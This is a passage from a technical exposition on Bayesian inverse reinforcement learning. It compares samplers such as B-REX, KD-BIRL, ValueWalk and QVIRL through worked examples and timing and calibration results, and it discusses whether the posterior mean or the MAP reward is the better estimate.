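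Neither change reduces the computation per step, because the sampler still solves the decision problem for every proposal. Michini's thesis later reduces this computation with real-time dynamic programming. The algorithm first runs value iteration on only the demonstrated states and those within one move of them. It then simulates the resulting policy from a demonstrated state, adds the visited states and their neighbours, and repeats until no new states appear. Michini reports running times about ten times shorter than with exact solvers on large grids. The likelihood now uses approximate action values, so the sampler targets an approximate posterior. If a better route lies outside these states, the algorithm may never find it, and may then count a demonstrator's sensible first step towards that route as a mistake.

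### Gradient-based proposals

A walk that knows which way the density rises can make long moves without landing in improbable places. For a softmax likelihood with known β, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

β Σ_i [∇Q*(s_i,a_i) − Σ_b P(b | s_i, R) ∇Q*(s_i,b)],

and ∇Q* is the expected discounted number of visits to each state under the optimal policy. The stored inverse already contains these numbers, so the gradient takes little extra work once the program has solved for Q*.

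Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient to simulate a particle that starts with a random push and slides over the surface of the log density. For smooth densities with independent coordinates, the number of gradient evaluations per effective sample grows as the fourth root of the number of unknowns. With ten times as many rewards, it needs about 1.8 times as many gradient evaluations, while a random walk needs ten times as many steps. However, each trajectory takes many gradient evaluations, and each evaluation needs a new Q*. Kinks in Q* make the simulated path less accurate and so cause more rejections, but they do not change the target, because the sampler still accepts or rejects the end point by its true density.

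Gradients don't solve the problem of separate peaks. A particle starting at a peak needs enough energy to cross the valley. With two unknowns and the standard normal push, its chance of crossing is at most the ratio of the valley's density to the peak's. In the door-and-lottery example with ten choices of each kind, at most one trajectory in 2,000 crosses.

Another approach is to choose more carefully which rewards to solve for. Balakrishnan et al., in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, use the likelihoods computed so far to predict the likelihoods of other rewards, then solve the decision problem for the most promising candidates. To avoid solving for equivalent rewards, their method first maps to a single point all rewards that differ only in ways that leave the optimal policy unchanged. On synthetic and real-world tasks,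 it found, with few solves, several reward functions that fitted the data. It returns a set of good candidates, whose frequencies are not posterior probabilities.

### Scoring ranked trajectories

All these methods still need Q* for each new reward they evaluate. We could avoid that by sampling action values and computing the rewards from them, which keeps the softmax likelihood, or by replacing the likelihood.

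Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, take the second route. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (B-REX), uses rankings of trajectories. If someone prefers trajectory τ_j to τ_i, the likelihood of that preference is

exp(β R(τ_j)) / [exp(β R(τ_i)) + exp(β R(τ_j))],

where R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Computing this needs no planning, and doesn't even need the transition probabilities.

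For Atari games, Brown and Niekum first train a neural network to predict rewards from the screen images. They then freeze all but the last layer, whose weights w multiply a vector of learned features. The return of a trajectory is the dot product of w and the trajectory's total features. The program computes these totals once and stores them, so each proposal takes only a few multiplications per preference. The sampler generated 100,000 reward functions in about 5 minutes on a laptop. A single sample from standard Bayesian IRL would require training a reinforcement learning agent for more than 10 hours.

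The gap is a factor of about 12 million per proposal if the standard method trains a new agent from scratch every time. Brown and Niekum considered reusing earlier training, but found no guarantee that it would be faster or give values accurate enough for the likelihood ratios. The 100,000 samples are correlated, so the effective sample size is smaller.

The softmax compares the demonstrator's action with every other available action, while B-REX compares only the recorded trajectories with each other. In the 3 × 3 gridworld, we can infer from the demonstrator's detour that the unsafe cell has a low reward. If no ranked trajectory enters that cell, its reward is not part of any return, so when each cell has a separate reward, we can't learn anything about it from the preferences. On the other hand, B-REX doesn't need good trajectories. Its β measures the reliability of the rankings, so even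 clumsy play is informative if someone has ranked it correctly.

The changes to the reward that leave the likelihood unchanged are also different. With trajectories of equal length, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, as before. But if the better trajectory has 100 steps and the worse one 60, adding 0.1 to every reward increases the gap in returns by 4, which multiplies the odds of the observed preference by about 55 at β = 1. If longer games tend to rank higher in the data, the likelihood therefore favours positive rewards everywhere.

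The posterior is also conditional on the frozen features, and even with those features fixed, the rankings may not narrow it much. The likelihood depends on the weights w only through differences between the trajectories' total features, so 12 ranked trajectories can inform at most 11 directions in weight space. If the last layer has 64 weights, the likelihood gives no direct information about at least 53 directions, and the posterior there depends only on the prior and its correlations with the informed directions.

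### Precomputing solutions for a set of rewards

A program can also solve all its decision problems before it starts sampling. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the record into groups of actions and explain each group by a single subgoal, a state that has a positive reward while every other state has zero reward. They allow only states that the demonstrator visited as subgoals, so the number of solves is at most the number of different states in the record, however long the sampler runs. On Michini's 400-state grid, the solves took 15.3 seconds and each sampling step took 0.21 seconds. The predictions settled within ten steps, so the whole run took 17.4 seconds. Standard Bayesian IRL took 344 seconds.

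The target is now a posterior over groupings and subgoals. Each action's likelihood is still a softmax over Q*, but the prior allows only single-goal reward functions. A reward with one positive state cannot represent a state to avoid, so the detour in the 3 × 3 gridworld would look like either a mistake or a series of small goals along the way. The formula Michini and How print for resampling a group's subgoal also contains an error, because it adds the probabilities of the group's actions, whereas independent choices require their product. For ten actions that each have probability 0.9 under one subgoal and 0.6 under another, the sum favours the first by 1.5 to 1 and the product by 58 to 1.

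Mandyam and colleagues precompute behaviour instead of action values. In their kernel density method, KD-BIRL, each training choice (s_j,a_j) comes with a known reward function R_j. The estimated likelihood of a recorded pair (s,a) under a candidate reward R is

p(s,a | R) ≈ Σ_j K′(R,R_j) K((s,a),(s_j,a_j)) / Σ_l K′(R,R_l),

where K and K′ are Gaussian functions that fall as their arguments become more different. Producing the training data may involve solving decision problems, but the sampler solves none. The sums over training choices with the same reward function also stay the same throughout the run. With 1,000 recorded choices and five training rewards, a program can reduce each likelihood to 5,000 stored numbers and five weights.

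Suppose the training agents in stop-or-go had rewards x = −1 and x = 1 and chose "go" 12% and 88% of the time, respectively, and that K′ has a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimated probability of going at x = 0.5 is then 0.87, whereas the softmax with β = 2 gives 0.73. At x = 3 the estimate is only 0.88, because no training agent chose "go" more often than that, while the softmax gives 0.998. The likelihood is flat beyond the training rewards, so the posterior there follows the prior.

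KD-BIRL estimates the joint probability of the state and the action, whereas the softmax gives the probability of an action in a given state. How often the demonstrator visits each state therefore counts as evidence about its reward, and the result can be misleading if the training agents started from different places or faced different transitions.

Mandyam and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true likelihood as the training data grow, provided the training rewards cover the whole space of rewards. The posterior then concentrates on the rewards that predict the demonstrator's behaviour, though the theorem gives no rate. Covering the whole space is hard because, with 25 separate rewards, training on every combination of only two values for each would take 2²⁵ tasks, or about 34 million. In a 5 × 5 grid with training data from three other reward functions, the posterior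 mean was highest in the correct corner but wrong in some other cells. For larger problems, Mandyam and colleagues describe the reward with a few feature weights, which has the same limits as before.

A second reason given for avoiding Q* is that a likelihood built from it may not lead to rational updates. That likelihood is written as proportional to exp(βQ*), and the objection applies only if a program leaves out the softmax's normalizing sum.

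The most demanding test of KD-BIRL simulated sepsis treatment. A neural network compressed the 46 measurements in each patient state, together with the treatment, into three features. With fewer than 1,000 expert choices, KD-BIRL's sampled rewards led to policies that lost about as much value as those of a 2021 variational method, or less. The variational method used only the expert's choices, while KD-BIRL also used data from four tasks with known rewards. A version of the variational method whose prior came from those tasks gave much more variable results.

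## Sampling action values instead of rewards

Finding Q* from a reward function takes planning, but finding the reward function from Q* takes a single sweep over the states and actions. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′).

With 400 states and 9 actions, computing the reward from the action values takes one sweep of about 2.9 million operations, compared with 91 million for two rounds of policy iteration. ValueWalk, a sampler introduced by Bajgar and colleagues in 2024, uses this difference by moving through the space of action values and computing the matching reward at each point.

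Sampling action values instead of rewards loses nothing, because every vector of action values corresponds to exactly one reward function. For any Q, the formula defines a reward, Q satisfies the Bellman equation for that reward, and the equation has only one solution. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had used a related calculation in 2021, but with a single estimate of Q* instead of a distribution.

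### One step of ValueWalk

In a finite MDP with known transitions, ValueWalk evaluates each candidate vector Q, which has one number per state-action pair, as follows.

1. Find the best action in each state according to Q, and call this policy π.
2. Build the matrix P̄, whose entry for (s,a) and (s′,a′) is T(s,a,s′) if π takes a′ in s′, and 0 otherwise.
3. Compute R = (I − γP̄)Q, where I is the identity matrix. This is the equation above in matrix form.
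4. Evaluate the reward prior at R and multiply it by the determinant of I − γP̄.
5. Evaluate the softmax likelihood of the demonstrations directly from Q.
6. Multiply the results of steps 4 and 5 to get the unnormalised posterior density.

The sampler then accepts or rejects Q and R together, and the accepted rewards are draws from the reward posterior.

Suppose an agent has one state and two buttons, both of which lead back to that state, and γ = 0.9. If the candidate action values Q are 8 and 7, the rewards are 8 − 0.9 × 8 = 0.8 and 7 − 0.9 × 8 = −0.2. Planning with these rewards confirms the first value, since pressing the first button forever earns 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. With β = 2, a recorded press of the first button has a likelihood of 0.88, which the program computes from Q without using the rewards.

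The number of sampled values has to match the number of unknown rewards. If rewards depend only on the state, most vectors Q correspond to no permitted reward function, so Bajgar and colleagues sample the state values V instead, as they did in their gridworld runs. Known rewards cause a similar problem because they confine Q to a lower-dimensional surface. In a later example with one unknown cell, Bajgar and colleagues (2026) gave each known reward a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of fixing it. Feature weights are harder to handle. If five weights determine all 400 rewards, the possible vectors Q form a five-dimensional surface, which a random walk through Q-space would almost never hit.

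### Why the prior needs a determinant

The reward prior is a density over rewards, but the sampler moves through action values, so the prior density must be multiplied by the factor by which volumes change when action values are mapped to rewards. In the two-button example, while the first button is better, the rewards are 0.1Q₁ and Q₂ − 0.9Q₁. A small square of action values with side d then maps to a parallelogram of rewards with area 0.1d². Under a uniform prior between −1 and 1 for each reward, the density over rewards is 0.25, so the density over action values is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The factor of 0.1 is the determinant of I − γP̄.

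The matrix depends on Q only through the policy, so the determinant is constant within each reward optimality region but can differ between regions. In the two-room world, where the agent can stay or move in each room, the determinant has the following values at γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Determinant |
|---|---|
| Stay in both rooms | 0.01 |
| Move in one room, stay in the other | 0.1 |
| Move in both rooms | 0.19 |

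For deterministic transitions, the determinant is the product of 1 − γ^L over all closed loops under the policy, where L is the number of states in each loop. A policy that stays in both rooms has two loops of length one, and a policy that moves in both has one loop of length two.

Leaving out the determinant therefore favours policies with many short loops. Suppose the observer has watched the demonstrator only in room B, where it always stays, and the correct posterior gives even odds on whether it would stay or move in room A. A sampler without the determinant would give staying a 91% probability.

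Bajgar and colleagues nevertheless found that their samples did not differ significantly when they omitted the term. Their 3 × 3 gridworld probably explains much of this. If moves never fail, a policy that reaches the terminal cell from every other cell has no loops, so its determinant is 1. Fifty steps from a demonstrator heading for that cell make most other policies improbable, so the determinant is the same across nearly all of the posterior. The finding may not hold in large problems where the demonstrations cover few states.

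Dropping the term is also most tempting in large problems. A standard identity reduces the term to the determinant of an N × N matrix, but with 400 states computing this determinant still takes about 43 million operations, far more than the sweep. Bajgar and colleagues point out that a program can store the determinant and recompute it only when the policy changes. But with hundreds of states, a sampler that changes all the action values at once will change the best action in some state at almost every step, so the program can rarely reuse the stored determinant.

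### The softmax stand-in for the maximum

In their experiments, Bajgar and colleagues replace the maximum over the next actions with an average weighted by softmax probabilities, because the average is differentiable everywhere. A second coefficient, separate from β and written κ here, controls how closely the average approximates the maximum. If the next state's actions are worth 1 and 0, the average is 0.88 at κ = 2 and 0.99995 at κ = 10. With γ = 0.9, using κ = 2 makes the inferred reward for moving to that state about 0.11 too high.

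At κ = β, the average equals the state's value for the self-consistent Boltzmann demonstrator, who expects to keep making errors. The sampler would then be fitting a different model of the demonstrator. A high κ avoids this except near ties between actions. The determinant formula also becomes approximate, because it ignores that the weights in P̄ now change with Q. The paper's proof that ValueWalk's rewards follow the reward posterior applies to the case where the exact maximum is used.

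### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

ValueWalk samples action values with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the gradient-based method from the previous section. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012) traces the method to a 1987 paper that combined MCMC with simulations of molecular motion. The method is usually pictured as a frictionless puck sliding over a surface of varying height, an image that *Sampling Constrained Continuous Probability Distributions* (2022) takes from the statistician Radford Neal. The height at Q is minus the log posterior density, so values with high posterior density lie in the valleys.

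For each proposal, the program draws a momentum for every coordinate from a standard normal distribution. The total energy H is the height plus half the sum of the squared momenta. The program then simulates the slide with the leapfrog method. Each leapfrog step changes the momentum by half a step along the slope, moves the position by a full step, and changes the momentum by another half-step using the slope at the new position. The program accepts the final position with probability min{1, exp(H_start − H_end)}.

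A perfect simulation would keep H constant and accept every proposal. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods in Quantum Field Theories* (2019) explains that the motion also preserves volume, so the acceptance rule needs no determinant for the move. The determinant in ValueWalk corrects for the change from rewards to action values and is part of the density being sampled.

For example, take one unknown with a standard normal posterior, starting at 1 with a momentum of 0.5. Six leapfrog steps of size 0.5 move it to −0.94. The energy falls slightly, from 0.625 to 0.621, so the sampler is certain to accept the move. Twelve steps would take twice the computation and bring the unknown almost back to where it started.

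With too few steps, the method behaves like a random walk again, and with too many, it wastes computation. Hoffman and Gelman (2011) addressed this sensitivity in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*. ValueWalk uses their sampler, NUTS, which automatically tunes the step size and extends the path forwards and backwards until it starts to double back.

Every leapfrog step needs the slope of the log posterior. In action-value coordinates, for the exact maximum, it is

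Σ_i β[e(s_i,a_i) − Σ_b P(b | s_i) e(s_i,b)] + (I − γP̄)ᵀ ∇log P(R),

where e(s,a) is a vector with a 1 for that state-action pair and zeros elsewhere. The first part raises the value of each recorded action and lowers the values of all the actions available in that state in proportion to their probabilities. The second takes the slope of the reward prior and passes it back through the matrix, which takes another sweep. With 400 states and 9 actions, the density and slope together take about 6 million operations, leaving out the determinant. A trajectory of 30 steps then takes about 0.02 seconds on a computer that performs 10 billion operations a second. In reward space the same number of steps would take about 0.27 seconds if each one needed two rounds of policy iteration.

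The posterior density over Q has kinks where two actions tie, because of the maximum, and can also jump there, because of the determinant. The gradient doesn't reflect a jump, so the simulated trajectory crosses it as if the density were continuous, and the acceptance test may then reject the whole trajectory. *Discontinuous Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for discrete parameters and discontinuous likelihoods* (2017) handles jumps in otherwise piecewise smooth densities. *Numerical Generalized Randomized Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for piecewise smooth target densities* (2025) uses ordinary Hamiltonian motion inside each smooth region and special updates at the boundaries. ValueWalk instead uses a softmax to smooth the kinks and jumps.

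Mukherjee and Vats (2026) observe in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies* that ready-made software has made it hard for users to see how the method works. An analyst who runs a standard package on action values could easily overlook the missing determinant and the boundaries between regions.

Sampling action values does not remove separate peaks from the posterior either. The softmax log-likelihood is concave in Q, so it has no separate peaks on its own. But the reward prior is no longer log-concave when written in terms of Q, because the rewards depend on a maximum over action values, so the posterior can still have them. Since the change of coordinates is continuous and reversible, two clusters of reward functions separated by improbable ones become two clusters of action values, also separated by improbable ones.

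### The speed comparison

Bajgar and colleagues timed three samplers on gridworlds of 3 × 3, 6 × 6 and 12 × 12 cells: PolicyWalk, ValueWalk, and a version of PolicyWalk that uses Hamiltonian proposals but still samples rewards and plans with them. Including the third sampler separates the gain due to better proposals from the gain due to sampling action values instead of rewards. The table gives the seconds needed for one effective sample.

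| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| Original PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |

With nine states, Hamiltonian proposals hardly help, and nearly all the gain comes from avoiding planning. With 144 states, Hamiltonian proposals make the sampler 13 times faster, and sampling action values instead of rewards makes it another 24 times faster. At these rates, 400 effective samples would take PolicyWalk 27 hours, its Hamiltonian version two hours, and ValueWalk five minutes.

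ValueWalk's time barely grows between 36 and 144 states, which suggests that most of it is software overhead. The arithmetic for a sweep over 144 states takes a tiny fraction of a second, so the time will probably rise faster in larger problems. The ratios also depend on how each program was written. A version of PolicyWalk that updates a stored matrix inverse, as described in the previous section, does far less work per step when the policy seldom changes.

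To check that ValueWalk samples the right distribution, Bajgar and colleagues compared 1,000 of its samples on the 3 × 3 grid with a million from PolicyWalk, whose samples are much more correlated. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and found no significant difference for any of the nine rewards (all p-values exceeded 0.2). R-hat was at most 1.01 for each reward in the Hamiltonian runs.

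The test would miss gaps smaller than about four percentage points, even with 1,000 independent draws on one side and far more on the other. It also examines one reward at a time, so it could not detect an error in the correlations between cells. Still, the two programs compute the posterior in quite different ways, so a serious mistake in either would probably have shown up.

### Continuous states

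When states are continuous, a program cannot store a separate value for each one, so Bajgar and colleagues sample the parameters of a neural network that takes a description of the state and outputs an action value for each action. The likelihood is the same softmax. The program computes rewards and evaluates the prior only at a chosen set of state-action pairs. The prior is a Gaussian process, which favors similar rewards in similar situations.

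The reward formula needs the average value of the next state. If the analyst has a simulator, the program can draw several next states and average their values. With only recorded trajectories, it uses the one next state that followed, which is exact if transitions are deterministic. But if an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 2 or a state worth 0, then at γ = 0.9 the inferred reward will be 0.9 too low if the state worth 2 followed and 0.9 too high if the state worth 0 did. Having many similar transitions reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

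The continuous algorithm also makes a larger change by omitting the determinant. The network's parameters and the evaluated rewards need not be equal in number, so the simple correction doesn't apply. The result therefore depends on how the network represents Q as well as on the prior. In a problem with a single action value, a program that samples θ and computes Q as 10θ has the right distribution, while one that computes Q as θ³ gives extra weight to values near zero, even though both have the same prior, data and possible values for Q. Bajgar and colleagues call the output of the continuous version an approximate posterior. Their description of MCMC as producing samples from the true posterior applies to the finite version.

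ValueWalk was tested on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum, and landing a spacecraft. The learner had 1 to 15 expert trajectories and did not use the environment's transition model. ValueWalk ran for 5,000 or 10,000 steps. Training took 2 to 19 hours, and the larger runs used one high-end graphics card.

The comparison method, AVRIL from *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took 1 to 5 minutes. AVRIL uses variational inference. It approximates the posterior with a simple family of distributions, here independent normal distributions for the rewards, and adjusts their means and variances to improve the fit. A second network represents Q*, and a penalty with an adjustable weight λ encourages the rewards implied by Q* to be probable under the reward distribution. Training optimises both networks at once, so AVRIL never solves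 a decision problem inside a loop.

Both methods came close to the expert with 15 trajectories, but ValueWalk needed fewer. Bajgar and colleagues attribute this to ValueWalk's distribution over Q*, where AVRIL has only a point estimate. Predictions on 100 held-out trajectories fit that explanation. With more data, ValueWalk's average log-likelihood rose and its predictions became more certain. With little data on the landing task, AVRIL's average log-likelihood was about −10, which means it typically gave the expert's choice among four actions a probability of 0.00005. ValueWalk also used smaller networks, chosen separately for each task, but AVRIL usually did no better at those sizes, so network size alone doesn't explain the gap. ValueWalk takes hours longer to train, but both methods pick actions quickly once trained.

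### ValueWalk as the reference for QVIRL

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) used ValueWalk to evaluate their faster method, QVIRL. Like ValueWalk, QVIRL works with action values, but it fits a multivariate normal distribution to them by variational inference. Unlike the distribution in AVRIL, this one includes the correlations between action values that the Bellman equation creates. The maximum of several normal variables is not normal, so QVIRL approximates it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

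The experiment used 100 random gridworlds of 8 × 8 cells. The observer saw five demonstrations of at most five steps each, so they covered at most 25 of the 64 cells. ValueWalk drew 5,000 samples from the posterior for each gridworld. The table compares the methods with those samples and with the true rewards.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
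| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Difference from ValueWalk's predicted choices | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The fourth row gives the average distance, in units of reward, that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The last row gives the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of actions. ValueWalk is the reference, so it scores zero on both, and any errors in its samples would count against the other two methods.

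AVRIL is overconfident: its 90% intervals contain the true reward only about half the time, even though Bajgar and colleagues (2026) tuned λ on separate gridworlds to bring AVRIL as close to ValueWalk as possible. QVIRL's intervals have almost exactly the right coverage, but its predicted choices still differ from ValueWalk's by 0.21, not much less than AVRIL's 0.25, so good coverage of individual rewards does not guarantee that a method ranks actions as the exact posterior does.

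The simulated demonstrator closely matches the observer's model. It chooses by a softmax over Q* with β = 2, the observer assumes the same β, and the true rewards come from the normal distribution that the observer uses as its prior. Under those conditions an exact posterior gives 90% coverage on average, however informative the data are. The coverage figures therefore test the computation, and they don't show how well the method would work on a person whose mistakes follow some other pattern. The one mismatch is that the generator made the 10% of cells with the highest rewards terminal. The prior treats every cell alike, even though the observer knows which cells are terminal. That may account for part of ValueWalk's small shortfall from 90%.

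A method can also achieve good coverage without learning anything, since the prior's own 90% intervals contain 90% of rewards drawn from it. The log density is a better test, but if the prior's standard deviation is 3, as the notation suggests, the prior alone would score about −2.52 per cell, only slightly below ValueWalk's −2.43. With so few demonstrations, the posterior for an average cell is still close to the prior. AVRIL scored far worse than the prior alone would have.

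### Where MCMC is worth the computation

Samples from the exact posterior can reveal failures that an approximate method's own output does not show. In a 3 × 3 gridworld with a wide prior, Bajgar and colleagues (2026) found that AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine cells, compared with 40 to 64 for ValueWalk's samples. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 shrank AVRIL's standard deviation almost to zero in eight cells, and lowering λ to 0.1 returned the posterior essentially to the prior. AVRIL's output alone would not show which setting was right.

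The exact samples can also guide the choice of approximation. Variational inference requires choosing a family of distributions in advance, and a symmetric family would poorly fit the long lower tail for the unsafe cell in the earlier 3 × 3 grid. Bajgar and colleagues suggest running ValueWalk on a small problem to choose the family, then using a variational method on the large one. This assumes that the posterior has a similar shape in both problems.

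Some applications need accurate uncertainty more than speed. In active learning, the learner chooses which situation to ask the demonstrator about next, and an overconfident method will stop asking about the situations where it has most to learn. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates proved unreliable for this purpose. The experiments instead used PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals in a structured environment, and the faster ValueWalk where every state had its own random reward. The program restarted sampling from scratch after each new demonstration, ran 100 warm-up steps, then drew 200 to 1,000 samples and kept every other one. This was practical because the environments were small. For action values learned from raw video-game images, Bajgar and colleagues (2026) used QVIRL, which trained in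 about 90 minutes on one game and 7 hours on another. They had no exact posterior to check it against.

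## Posterior mean or MAP: which reward to use

A sampler returns thousands of reward functions, but a learner needs one policy to act, and a description of what the demonstrator wants usually names one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir recommended the posterior mean for both purposes. Four years later, Choi and Kim argued that the mean can be inconsistent with the demonstrations and that the MAP reward, which has the highest posterior density, is a better choice.

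### Which loss each estimate minimises

A Bayesian point estimate minimises the average of a loss function over the posterior, where the loss measures how bad each possible error is. The best estimate is the posterior mean if the loss is the sum of the squared errors in each state's reward, and the posterior median of each state's reward if the loss is the sum of the absolute errors.

The MAP reward also corresponds to a loss function, which is 0 if the estimate lies within a tiny distance of the true reward and 1 otherwise. As that distance shrinks, the estimate with the lowest expected loss approaches the MAP reward. This loss is odd because it penalizes a slightly wrong estimate as much as a very wrong one.

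The three estimates can be far apart. In stop-or-go with β = 2, a uniform prior on x between −1 and 1 and three "go" choices, the mean is 0.56, the median is 0.63 and the MAP reward is 1. The likelihood increases with x, so the MAP reward is at the upper bound of the prior even after a single "go", when the mean is only 0.28.

### Theorem 3: planning for the mean reward

For a learner that has to act, the loss that matters is the value its policy gives up. Ramachandran and Amir define the policy loss as

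‖V*(R) − V^π(R)‖_p,

where V*(R) and V^π(R) list the optimal value and the policy's value for every state, and the p-norm combines the differences into one number. For p = 1 it adds them up, and for p = 2 it takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Finding the policy with the lowest expected loss looks hard, since each reward function in the posterior has its own optimal policy. Their Theorem 3 states that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward is the answer for every p.

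For p = 1, the proof takes three steps. Write R̄ for the posterior mean reward.

1. For a fixed policy, values are linear in the rewards, so the average of the values is the value of the average: E[V^π(s,R)] = V^π(s,R̄).
2. The expected loss is then Σ_s E[V*(s,R)] − Σ_s V^π(s,R̄). The first sum is the same for every policy.
3. The optimal policy for R̄ makes V^π(s,R̄) as large as possible in every state at once, so it minimises the expected loss.

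The learner then solves one planning problem instead of thousands. The argument also works if we weight the states by the learner's probability of starting in them, which gives the expected return that most experiments report. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same linearity for a learner that may face different transition probabilities from the demonstrator. In each new environment, the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward minimises the expected loss.

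The theorem compares policies that the learner fixes in advance. A learner that could find out more about the reward while acting might do better by exploring first, and planning for the mean reward does not account for this.

### Why the proof does not cover every p

Ramachandran and Amir show that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward maximises the expected value of every state, then conclude that it minimises the expected p-norm of the loss for all p. This step fails for p above 1, because the norm combines the losses of different states within each reward function before the expectation averages over reward functions.

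In this counterexample, an episode starts in one of two states and ends after one choice, between a and b in one state and between c and d in the other. Two reward functions are equally likely. Under the first, b is worth 1 more than a, and d is worth 10 more than c. Under the second, a is worth 0.9 more than b, and c is worth 11 more than d. On average, b is worth 0.05 more than a, and c is worth 0.5 more than d, so the optimal policy for the mean reward is (b, c).

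| Policy | Losses under the first reward | Losses under the second reward | Expected 1-norm | Expected 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b, c) | 0 and 10 | 0.9 and 0 | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| (a, c) | 1 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 5.50 | 5.02 |
| (b, d) | 0 and 0 | 0.9 and 11 | 5.95 | 5.52 |
| (a, d) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 11 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The mean reward's policy is best in the 1-norm, as the proof implies, but (a, c) is better in the 2-norm. Both policies lose 10 under the first reward by choosing c. The policy (a, c) loses a further 1 under that reward, which raises the 2-norm only from 10 to 10.05. The mean reward's policy instead loses 0.9 under the second reward, where the 2-norm is the full 0.9 because the policy has no other loss.

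The gap matters little in practice, since Ramachandran and Amir measured policy loss with the 1-norm in their experiments and most later work reports expected return. But the theorem does not justify using the mean when large losses matter disproportionately.

### Choi and Kim's case for the peak

Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean averages over the whole reward space, "including infinitely many rewards that induce policies inconsistent with the behaviour data". The mean can therefore have an optimal policy that disagrees with the data. The MAP reward is a single point, so improbable rewards elsewhere do not shift it. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the same reason for preferring MAP.

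Their example has five states in a chain and γ = 0.9. Action a₁ moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and action a₂ jumps back to the leftmost state, s₁. The true rewards are 0.1 in s₁, 1 in the rightmost state, s₅, and 0 in the other states, so a₁ is optimal everywhere. The observer sees the optimal action in every state and infers only the rewards of s₁ and s₅, which lie between 0 and 1. The priors are normal with standard deviation 1, centred on the true values.

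The posterior mean reward lies outside the reward optimality region of the demonstrated policy, and its optimal policy chooses a₂ in s₁. Under a uniform prior, the optimal policy for the posterior mean chooses a₂ in both s₁ and s₂. The optimal policy for the MAP reward matches the demonstrator's policy in both cases.

We assume that a move off either end leaves the agent where it is. Action a₁ is then optimal in every state as long as the reward of s₁ is at most 0.26 times that of s₅. If the ratio is between 0.26 and 0.32, only the choice in s₁ changes, and above 0.32 the choice in s₂ changes too.

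Choi and Kim stress that the posterior mean fails even though they set the prior mean to the true reward. But they restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, which cuts off most of each normal distribution and leaves prior means of 0.47 for s₁ and 0.54 for s₅. The ratio of these means is 0.87, far outside the demonstrator's region. So the prior mean favoured a₂, and the recorded choices moved the mean only part of the way towards that region.

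### When the better bet contradicts the demonstrator

In stop-or-go, a smaller version of the chain, let β = 2 and let the prior on x be uniform between −1 and 0.2, so going is probably the worse choice. The demonstrator goes once. The MAP reward is 0.2, so a MAP learner goes too. The posterior mean is −0.25, so a learner that uses it stops, even though the only demonstration was a "go".

Stopping is the better decision if the model is right. The "go" raises the probability that x is positive only from 17% to 28%, because a demonstrator with β = 2 often goes by mistake. The expected reward for going is still −0.25, and the posterior mean turns positive only after five "go" choices in a row. A learner that copied the first choice would ignore both the prior and the demonstrator's known error rate.

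If the demonstrator never errs, the analyst should assume a higher β. When the record covers every state and β is very large, nearly all of the posterior lies in one reward optimality region. The posterior mean lies there too, so the recorded actions are optimal under it. In the five-state chain with a uniform prior, the posterior mean would be about 0.09 for s₁ and 0.67 for s₅, and a₁ would be optimal everywhere.

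MAP has an advantage when the analyst can't tell how reliable the demonstrator is. With a flat prior and only "go" choices, the MAP reward is at the upper bound for any positive β the analyst assumes, so the policy doesn't depend on β, whereas the posterior mean's policy does. Choi and Kim's argument for MAP is strongest here, as a defence against assuming too low a β.

The posterior mean can also conflict with the demonstrator's choices when the record is incomplete, and raising β does not help. In the earlier door example, the observer never sees which prize the demonstrator prefers to a sure payment of 1. After three openings, the posterior has peaks at (1.53, 0) and (0, 1.53), but its mean is (0.77, 0.77), which values both prizes below the sure payment.

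A learner that plans for the mean reward takes the sure payment, although the demonstrator opened the door every time. A MAP learner opens the door and takes the prize favoured by the posterior peak it picked. It expects a reward of 1.53 but receives 0.77 on average, because it has an even chance of picking the wrong peak. Only the demonstrator knows which prize is good, so the learner is wrong to copy its decision to open the door.

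Ramachandran and Amir warned that a MAP estimate is less representative than the mean when the posterior has several peaks. The example supports using the mean to choose a policy. But the mean describes what the demonstrator wants no better than the MAP reward does, because it makes both prizes moderately good. The posterior density at the mean is only a quarter of the density at either peak.

### The peak depends on the coordinates

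The MAP reward has a further weakness that the mean does not share. It depends on how the analyst writes the reward down.

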